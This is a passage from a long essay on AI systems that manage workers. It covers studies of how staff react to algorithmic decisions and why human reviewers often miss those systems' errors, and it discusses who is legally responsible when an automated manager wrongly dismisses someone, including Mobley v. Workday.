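People may object less to software's judgment when they can challenge it. *The rise of the bot boss* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes research on how Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism, in 2010. In the research, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Jason Thatcher and four colleagues analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders.

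ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism. Unlike a spell-checker, it could overrule contributors, and they objected. They could not change the program themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could have the developers adjust it. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

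The editors were volunteers, so an editor who lost an argument with ClueBot lost no pay. The research is also a case study, so we cannot compare ClueBot with an identical bot that allowed no appeals. Still, the resistance produced useful information about the bot's mistakes. A dismissed warehouse worker may know just as much about a mistake but have no committee to report it to. There is also some evidence from ordinary firms. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German companies in which consulting the workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

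### Why do the studies disagree?

On average, people react badly to algorithmic decisions about staff. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies covering 24,578 people. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness and trust, and made organizations less attractive. How strongly people reacted depended on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision, so the average does not predict how a particular workforce will respond. It does suggest that the favourable results at Alibaba and in Choi and Chao's experiments are less typical than the unfavourable ones.

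The kind of task probably explains part of the disagreement. A warehouse worker who receives a list of goods to collect hardly needs the sender to know anything about him, and a machine's impartiality is an advantage. In a performance review, he wants someone to know that he trained two newcomers that month. This would explain why people accept software that assigns routine work more readily than software that evaluates their performance.

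An older field experiment on performance feedback, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, fits this pattern. AI analysis improved the feedback and could raise employees' productivity, but telling employees that the feedback came from an AI made them less productive. At Alibaba, by contrast, workers were more productive when they believed an algorithm was in charge. An employer might keep the gain by hiding the AI's involvement, much as Luna sometimes did with job applicants, but its staff could not then object to the way it judged them.

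Assigning work can also require judgment. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases that either managers or an algorithm had compiled. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points, probably because managers knew which analyst suited which case. The experiment measured output, not fairness, but it gives reason to doubt that Alibaba's productivity gain would carry over to the hospital project, where the tasks and the people vary much more.

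Whether the news is good or bad cannot fully explain these results. Newman and colleagues studied layoffs as well as promotions, and the algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between the two. Their participants judged how a company treated other people, whereas Choi and Chao's imagined losing their own bonus or job. Someone who has lost out to a colleague has reason to wonder whether the boss prefers that colleague, and an AI decision removes that suspicion. Choi and Chao's AI also reviewed the person's past behaviour and similar cases, so it may have seemed less like a formula.

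Choi and Chao also suggest a distinction between gaining something and keeping it. They cite earlier research in which applicants reacted better to an acceptance from a person than from an algorithm, but had no such preference about rejections. An applicant may enjoy being chosen by a future colleague, while an established employee mainly wants to know that nobody has cheated her.

Whether workers see software's decisions as fair also depends heavily on what they expect from human managers. Choi and Chao cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which, among Americans who saw racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and evaluation as a problem, 54% thought AI would make the process fairer and 13% thought it would make matters worse. In another study they cite, people who anticipated discrimination preferred an algorithm, but lost that preference after learning that it had been trained on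 human judgments. A worker who hopes to escape a prejudiced boss therefore needs to know whether the system was trained on that boss's past ratings.

### Monitoring, strain and exhaustion

Experiments record reactions to one decision or a few weeks of work. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, looks at employees who work under such software all the time. It uses Eurofound's 2024 survey, in which 19% of employees in the EU said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said that one allocated their tasks, and 10% said that one set their working hours. Some people are presumably in more than one group.

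Employees under any of these systems were more likely to report job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed a worker's resources, such as autonomy and support. The link was strongest for monitoring and automated scheduling and weakest for task allocation. Monitoring was also the function most consistently linked to poor health and well-being. Among employees with job strain, those under monitoring reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict, and less engagement. The combination was slightly worse than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. Automated scheduling showed no such pattern and may have slightly softened the effects of strain.

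Eurofound relied on employees' own answers in a single survey, so its results do not show that monitoring caused the exhaustion. Employers may install monitoring where the work is already intense, or exhausted employees may be more aware of the software that counts their calls. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after monitoring began, or introduce it at randomly chosen sites.

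Local conditions also seem to matter. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, link some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management to lower autonomy and more intense work. They found these links almost entirely in the EU's central and eastern member states, while results in western countries were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labour market institutions. If they are right, harm to workers depends on how employers are allowed to use the software as well as on the software itself.

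### When a biased system feels fair

Employers may take workers' acceptance of a system as proof that it works. The researchers who ran the HKUST experiments warn in HKUST Business Review that organizations may spend too little on auditing AI once it is running, because it feels fairer than a human manager. Senior leaders can make this assumption too, not only their staff. The experiments did not measure how often companies audit their systems, so the warning is an inference. It is plausible, because an employer that sees no anger among workers has little reason to pay someone to look for errors.

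Workers who accept management by AI may also accept lower pay, an effect reported in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025). An employer could welcome this as a saving, even if staff were accepting less than their work was worth.

Complaints are a poor measure of fairness for the same reason. Suppose a human manager and an AI system each make 100 wrong decisions. If workers challenge 30 of the manager's and only 10 of the AI's, the employer will think the AI makes a third as many mistakes. To find the AI's other 90, the employer would have to check decisions that nobody had challenged.

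## Does a human reviewer make automated decisions fairer?

Workers seldom challenge a wrong decision that seems fair to them, so someone else has to find the error. Most rules on automated decisions assign this task to a human reviewer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as the default answer in new US rules for government AI. This approach assumes that a person who reviews a machine's decision will notice and correct its errors.

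To correct an automated decision that is wrong, a human reviewer has to see the case, have information that did not come from the machine, recognize the error, and be free to overrule the machine. If each of these conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the reviewer would correct only about 41% of the errors (0.8⁴).

### What reaches the reviewer

Software often decides which cases a human reviewer sees. If an agent sends a hospital director five names for promotion, she can reject any of them, but she won't learn about a sixth person who deserved to be on the list.

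Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice. Rules on review mostly address errors of commission, because they require a person to check the machine's decisions but not to look for problems it missed.

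A reviewer also needs something to compare the decision with. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how it worked. It also gives examples of successful oversight, such as drivers who took over from a self-driving car in danger and users who spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. The drivers could see the road, and the users already knew the facts. Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often overrode a risk score when it was wrong. They had the details of the report about the child as well as the score.

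Software can help a reviewer find such information. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on court files. Reviewers had to check whether a claim met the legal requirements when the defendant had not answered it. In 204 paired comparisons, reviewers were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant. It cited the evidence for its suggestions so that reviewers could look it up. This only helps if the evidence is in the file. If a warehouse worker left her station because she felt faint and nobody recorded it, the reviewer won't find the reason by checking citations.

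### Following biased advice

The University of Washington experiment, in which 528 people showed little racial bias when they chose job candidates unaided, also tested how they chose with advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave each participant four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants who rejected the fifth candidate therefore had to pick either two white candidates and one of the others, or one white candidate and both of the others.

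The advice came from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI's advice | Share of recommendations for white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
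| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Those who rated the advice as poor still largely followed it. When the AI recommended no white candidates for these jobs, they were about 45 points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than with no advice. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices about 13% away from stereotypes, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

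The participants were members of the public, and they had little reason to resist the AI's advice because the candidates were equally good. Accepting its choice was never a visible mistake, and the discrimination appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. A manager who approves one decision at a time can't see this kind of bias either. To find it, somebody has to compare the totals for each group.

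Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 other people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people to hire or lend to, and earned more if they chose well.

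Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "generic" AI that used sex and nationality in its predictions and strongly favoured men, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, since participants followed both systems equally. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they tended to favour men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

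However, these professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whether generic or fair. They departed from its advice partly because of their own preferences, including for men or women and for applicants of their own nationality. The advice still shifted their choices slightly in a consistent direction, which was enough to change which sex was disadvantaged.

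### An "AI employee" called ALEX-3

What an employer calls its software may also affect how carefully managers check the software's work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a study by Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Thirty-one percent said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their employer listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts.

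About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the results of the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had. In the last two cases, the employee supposedly reported to the manager.

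The researchers scored each manager with a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the errors that the manager finds. If there are 20 errors and the manager flags ten passages, eight of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53.

Across all 813 managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to the score or to any other main outcome. But among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their charts, those who thought they were checking an AI tool's work scored 0.44 on average, and those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work scored about 0.07 (16%) lower. There was no comparable drop when the supposed author was human.

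The same managers assigned themselves 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and assigned the AI system 8 points more. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for another review, compared with a rate of 50% when the author was an AI tool. When asking was free, 98% of the managers in the AI tool group asked, so for the main measure the researchers paid managers for asking if they had missed more than half of the errors and penalized them for asking if they had found most of them. Some of the extra requests may have been sensible, since these managers had missed more errors. But Wiles says they're "just kind of kicking it down the road," as quoted in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

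Some accounts of the experiment make the effect sound general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but omits that most managers showed no such effect. Rogelberg (2026) also omits this in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, whereas Krass makes it clear in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. If 23% of the final sample worked at organizations with AI agents on their org charts, the effect comes from fewer than 200 people divided among three labels. Those organizations also differed from the rest; for example, they were larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, but none of them reproduced it. The effect is plausible, but the experiment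 should be repeated with more managers from such firms.

The reviewers' low scores should worry an employer more than the effect of the label. Managers who regularly review documents at work averaged 0.48 out of 1 when they thought an AI tool had written the drafts. They had only four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five, so their scores may reflect the time limit as much as their ability.

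### Who feels free to overrule?

A reviewer who recognizes an error may still leave it uncorrected. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

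Concern for appearances can also distort a reviewer's choice to accept or overrule an AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers sorted items into categories and could switch from their own answer to an AI's recommendation. When a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, they relied on it 14% less, down from about 31% of the time, and got more answers wrong. They gave up correct answers to avoid looking dependent, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. In a company whose director has just paid for an AI manager, supervisors might well feel the opposite pressure, because one who overrules it every week may look like the problem.

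### When managers overrule a useful test

Giving managers complete freedom to overrule automated recommendations also has dangers. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to call centre work or data entry. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, which mattered in jobs that half of workers left within about three months.

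The researchers wanted to know whether managers who ignored the ratings knew something the test did not. In their model, a manager values applicant *i* at

*U*ᵢ = (1 − *k*)*a*ᵢ + *kb*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is how good the applicant would be for the firm, *b*ᵢ is everything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview, and *k* is the weight the manager gives to it. A manager with *k* = 0 overrules the test only when he has better information, so his exceptions should improve his hires. If managers who make more exceptions get worse hires, at least some of them must be biased or mistaken.

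The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating, then divided each manager's exceptions by the most he could have made. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and he hires one of each. He has hired one yellow over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have produced the maximum of six, so his exception rate is one-third.

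Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the average rate of exceptions, meaning hires made against the test's recommendation, was 22%. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Applicants rated green whom a manager first passed over and later hired stayed about 14% longer than the lower-rated red applicants the same manager had hired ahead of them. Where the firms recorded output per hour, exceptions did not raise it enough to make up for the shorter stays.

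The firms did not randomly assign managers to strict or loose rules. Hoffman and colleagues also could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned him down would look as if he had overruled the test. The researchers adjusted for local job markets and applicant quality, and the result held when there were enough greens to fill every vacancy. The result may not apply to complex jobs, where a manager's private knowledge is more useful. It also concerns how long people stayed, so it cannot show whether the exceptions favoured one sex or race.

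Unlike in hiring, someone who reviews a dismissal can usually only cancel the decision, not dismiss a worker the machine would have kept. But the reviewer can still show favouritism in choosing whom to spare. If a supervisor cancels half of his friends' deserved warnings and no one else's, the final record will favour his friends even if the system issued the warnings fairly. An employer should check overrides for bias as well as the machine's decisions.

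### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People cannot reliably carry out the oversight these policies call for. The policies also make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because officials and the public believe that somebody is catching the errors.

A hospital, for example, might refuse to buy a system it knew would wrongly discipline one worker in 20, but accept the same system if the seller promised that a manager would approve every decision. The seller can later say that the manager made the final decision, and the manager can say that she relied on the system. If she catches few of the errors, the promise has helped the seller more than the workers. Based on similar evidence, Walter (2023) concludes that employers and agencies should use human monitors only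 in the kinds of cases where they have been shown to prevent harm.

Defenders of human review can reply that error rates do not measure all of its value. A worker about to lose her job has reason to want someone to listen to her, even if that person seldom changes the result. A reviewer can also decide that a rule should not apply to an unusual case, which no one could learn from applying the rule correctly. Green accepts that individual judgment matters and does not want to abolish oversight.

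This reply is right about hearings, but most of the reviews that worry Green are not hearings. A manager who approves a file without speaking to the worker gives her no chance to explain. The argument therefore supports a right to be heard much more strongly than it supports requiring a manager to approve every decision.

### A month with 1,000 flags

The kind of review a worker gets often depends on the reviewer's workload. Green says in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

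Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous manager in a large company proposes 1,000 adverse decisions in a month. Reviewing them for three minutes each takes 50 hours, a part-time job for one person. At 20 minutes each, it takes 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. A company that bought the system to save on managers will be tempted to allow only three minutes per decision.

If the quick review catches 30% of the errors, it corrects 15 decisions and 35 stand. Each correction takes a little over three hours of work, which is well worth it if it saves someone's job. But the reviewer will also cancel some correct decisions. If she cancels 5% of the 950, she introduces about 48 new errors, about three times as many as she corrects. This hardly matters for minor warnings, but it matters a great deal if the decisions concern a driver who ignores safety rules.

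The company also can't easily tell whether the reviewer is doing her job. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 95% of the time. High agreement between the reviewer and the system could mean that the system is good, the reviewer is careless, or both.

The company can use the same hours better by reviewing fewer cases more carefully. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions are dismissals or large losses of pay, spending 20 minutes on each takes 33 hours, less than a quick look at everything. But errors in the other 900 go through unless the worker objects. If the 50 errors are evenly spread, 45 of them are in that group. Small decisions can also add up to a large one, as when warnings in the Baltimore warehouse led to dismissal. The company would have to make it easy for workers to challenge minor decisions, and anyone reviewing a dismissal would have to re-examine the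 warnings behind it.

### What would make a review meaningful?

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. The experiments provide more evidence about why reviews fail than about how to fix them. None tested longer reviews, a conversation with the worker or planted errors as a remedy, so the case for these rests on inference.

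Giving reviewers evidence from outside the system has the strongest support, because oversight worked when people could see the road or had the details of a child's case. A reviewer who sees only the system's log can check its arithmetic but not whether it recorded the right things. To check a late delivery, she might look at the building's door records or ask a colleague. At Andon Labs, a person had to tell Luna that the employee had already received warnings.

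The worker is often the best source of such evidence. She knows, for example, whether the scanner was broken or her supervisor sent her to another floor. The reviewer should hear her account before the decision takes effect, because a reviewer who has already approved a dismissal has a reason to defend it. Workers will sometimes lie, which is another reason to have independent records. Three minutes is not enough time to ask the worker or to check her answer.

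Reviewers should record their reasons for approving a decision as well as for overruling it. If only overrides require an explanation, approving is easier. Wiles and colleagues cite research showing that people examine information more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgment. For the same reason, they recommend naming one person responsible for each agent's work. Gaudeul and colleagues propose checking overrides for bias and telling reviewers how their decisions turned out. With such records, an employer could see which managers' overrides lead to better results, as Hoffman and colleagues did, and then give those managers more freedom and the others less.

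An employer can also test reviewers by adding invented cases with known errors to the queue and removing them before they affect anyone. If a reviewer catches six of 20, her estimated catch rate is 30%, although with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A warning for an absence that the worker's manager had approved would test whether the reviewer checks information beyond the form, whereas a warning dated 31 February would only test whether she reads it.

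## Who is answerable when an autonomous manager is wrong?

Even a careful reviewer will let some wrong decisions through. A worker who loses her job because of one may want an explanation, a remedy such as back pay or reinstatement, or someone to blame. We use the word "responsible" for all three, but a different person or organization may be responsible for each. For example, a supervisor who deserves the blame may not have the money for back pay, and an insurer that did not cause the loss may pay it instead.

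An AI system can tell a worker which deadlines she missed and which rule it applied, but that explanation may leave out what actually drove the decision. It owns nothing, so someone else has to pay any back pay. She can be angry with it, but it has no job or savings to lose.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that it can be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does. He held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator is responsible when the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither can predict its behaviour.

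In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the executive's company a great deal of money. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility. He also dismissed having a human expert check every result, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available, and the same objection applies to employers who promise human review of every decision.

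The usual reply is that whoever chose to deploy the system remains responsible. If tests show that one dismissal in 20 is wrong, an employer can foresee that some workers will be wrongly dismissed, even if it can't foresee which ones. Matthias considered such statistics useless for assigning responsibility because they don't rule out any particular error, but that seems too strict. We blame a haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes, even though it doesn't know which one will crash. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings. The Irish Times (2023) reports his later view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

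Gunkel (2017) groups answers to the question of who is responsible for a machine's mistakes into "instrumentalism 2.0", machine ethics and hybrid responsibility. Roughly, the first treats the machine as a tool whose users answer for it, the second as a moral agent, and the third as one member of a network that shares responsibility. The tool view serves a dismissed worker best, because the other two assign some or all of the responsibility to the machine, and she can't collect compensation from it.

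A narrower gap remains. Suppose a hospital tests its agent thoroughly, listens to the worker, and still dismisses her because of an error nobody had reason to expect. The law could make the hospital compensate her anyway, but nobody would deserve her resentment. The same can happen when a human manager believes a forged document.

### Blame for the nearest person

When someone does get blamed, it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

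Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that they took far more of the blame than their limited control deserved.

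A manager who has three minutes to review each of 1,000 decisions is in a similar position. If a dismissal turns out to be wrong, it carries her signature and not that of the director who set her workload. Reviewers can shift blame too, as some managers did in the BCG experiment with the "AI employee".

A worker can also be blamed for the system's mistake. Suppose the agent in the hospital project schedules testing of the new screens for Monday, but schedules copying of the records the tester needs for Wednesday. The tester misses her deadline, and the log records her as late. An agent that both plans the work and evaluates the staff may never connect her delay to its own schedule. A human project manager can make the same mistake, but the tester can show the manager the conflict in person. To protect the tester, the employer could have the software record what each late task was waiting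 for, and exclude delays caused by waiting from her evaluation.

### The employer pays first

A worker usually doesn't need to settle these questions before she claims a remedy, because the law directs most claims to the legal employer. In a simple example, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 the company settled for $365,000, or less than $1,825 for each of the more than 200 rejected applicants, without admitting wrongdoing.

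A fixed age limit needs no AI, though commentators often call this the first AI discrimination settlement. The case was easy because somebody had written the rule down. If an employer's agent learned from past hiring data to avoid older applicants, its code would contain no such rule, but the employer could still be liable for the result. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has expressly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

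However, employers aren't liable for every mistake. In most American states, an employer may dismiss someone for a false reason, as long as it isn't an unlawful one such as race or sex. A worker dismissed because the software confused them with a colleague may therefore have no claim, even though the error is obvious and everyone agrees who made it. Many other countries let employees challenge an unfair dismissal without showing discrimination.

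### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit over hiring is the main test of whether the software vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company. He sued Workday in February 2023, but did not sue any of the employers.

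Workday replied that anti-discrimination law covers employers, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. A company that only sells a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40.

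She had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical case in which a vendor knows its tool screens out graduates of historically black colleges, but the employers who buy it don't. The lawyer agreed that employers who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor wasn't liable either, nobody would be. This is a legal counterpart of Matthias's gap, except that here the vendor knew what the machine would do.

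Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intention. Her order concerned hiring, but she included firing, promotion and pay among the decisions that employers might otherwise hand to software to escape the law. The same theory could therefore apply to a company that sells an autonomous manager.

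Agency law normally requires the employer to have control over its agent, which is hard to establish when the employer can't inspect the software's rules. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can switch features off, override decisions or end the contract. These powers also weaken the case for a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible, because an employer that can turn a system off has some control over whether it keeps doing harm.

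Software that only makes recommendations is a harder case. Chang argues that the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, but not if they treat its output as one consideration among several. This would stop a vendor from avoiding liability by pointing to a reviewer who approves everything. It would also make the vendor's liability depend on how carefully its customers' staff review the recommendations. The vendor can't control that, though its software could record how often staff disagree with it.

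In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, even for people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that under this ruling an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The judge also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, as a proxy for disability. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

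More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The jobs and applicants may have differed between the two groups of employers, so this isn't a proper comparison, but the plaintiffs will need to answer it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

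### One dismissal, four parties

Suppose Rosa copies records for the hospital project and has an illness that requires regular treatment. Her department has approved time off for it. The agent has no access to the leave records, so it counts each date she misses as a failure and recommends dismissal. A manager approves the recommendation after three minutes.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
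|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Models can draw unfair conclusions from incomplete records | Better training, clearer warnings, or a ban on using the model for dismissals |
| Software vendor | The product counts late tasks even when nobody has connected it to leave records | Refusing to recommend dismissals until the customer connects them |
| Hospital | Rosa's leave was approved, and the two systems were separate | Connecting them, or giving reviewers more time |
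| Reviewer | The file listed 12 late tasks and gave no reasons | Asking Rosa, or refusing to sign |

Each of them can truthfully say that another could have prevented the dismissal. But one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. The hospital had every fact it needed, even if no single employee had them all, and it chose to let the agent judge Rosa. It is the natural party to reinstate her and pay her lost wages.

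The vendor comes next, because it knew about the defect across all its customers and could have fixed it once for everyone, whereas each hospital would have to discover it separately. If Rosa sued for disability discrimination, she could argue, as in *Mobley*, that the hospital had delegated its decision to the vendor. The model maker is harder to hold liable. Chang argues that a developer that publishes a model for anyone to use is not an agent of the employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. A developer that rents its model to the vendor may have no contract with the hospital either.

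The reviewer is unlikely to owe Rosa anything under federal discrimination law. The appeals court that covers California held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the main federal laws on race, sex and age discrimination. The hospital could still discipline the reviewer, and that is where she would most risk becoming a crumple zone. She approved the dismissal too quickly, but she didn't choose the three minutes or separate the two systems.

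The hospital and the vendor can also agree in advance on who finally pays by signing an indemnity, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. Chang sees this as a sensible way to divide the cost, and Rosa can still sue either of them. But if a dominant vendor makes every customer sign an indemnity in its favour, it has less reason to fix the software, and a small hospital may end up paying for a defect it could not see.

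### Could the AI be the employer?

Under present law an AI system can't be an employer. The federal statutes in *Mobley* define an employer as "a person engaged in an industry affecting commerce", and a legal person can be a human being or an organization such as a company, but not a program. Luna could interview staff and write their handbook, but Andon Labs held their contracts.

Company law is similar. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, and the United Kingdom requires each company to have at least one human director. The rules for officers below the board are sometimes less explicit, but officers owe legal duties to the company, and software can't owe duties or pay damages for breaching them. Giving an agent the title of chief technology officer, as HurumoAI did with Ash, doesn't make it an officer in law.

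There may be a way around this. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company under certain American statutes, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. The company, not the program, would still be the employer, but it might have no human owner and very little money.

A worker could win a case against such a company and collect nothing. If Luna's shop had been a separate company with no parent behind it, the $61,200 it had left in August might not have covered one large award and the lawyers' fees. Pressure to improve would also disappear. The 1993 decision on supervisors was based on the assumption that an employer that pays damages for an employee's discrimination will quickly correct that employee. Damages have that effect only if someone minds losing the money and has the power to change how the work is done.

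Replacing staff with agents can also weaken the legal protection of the workers who remain. The main federal law on race and sex discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the age discrimination law requires 20. Agents don't count as employees, so a business that once needed 40 people might run with 12 and a number of agents, and no longer be covered by either law even though its sales stayed the same. Some state laws cover smaller employers.

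### What should be on file?

To find out who could have prevented Rosa's dismissal, an investigator would need the rule the agent applied, the data it had at the time, the version of the model, the full prompt, and the name of whoever approved the decision. The data would show that the leave records were missing, and the rule would show whether the hospital or the vendor had decided to count every late task. The approval record should include how long the reviewer spent on the decision, because a signature doesn't show whether the review took three minutes or an hour.

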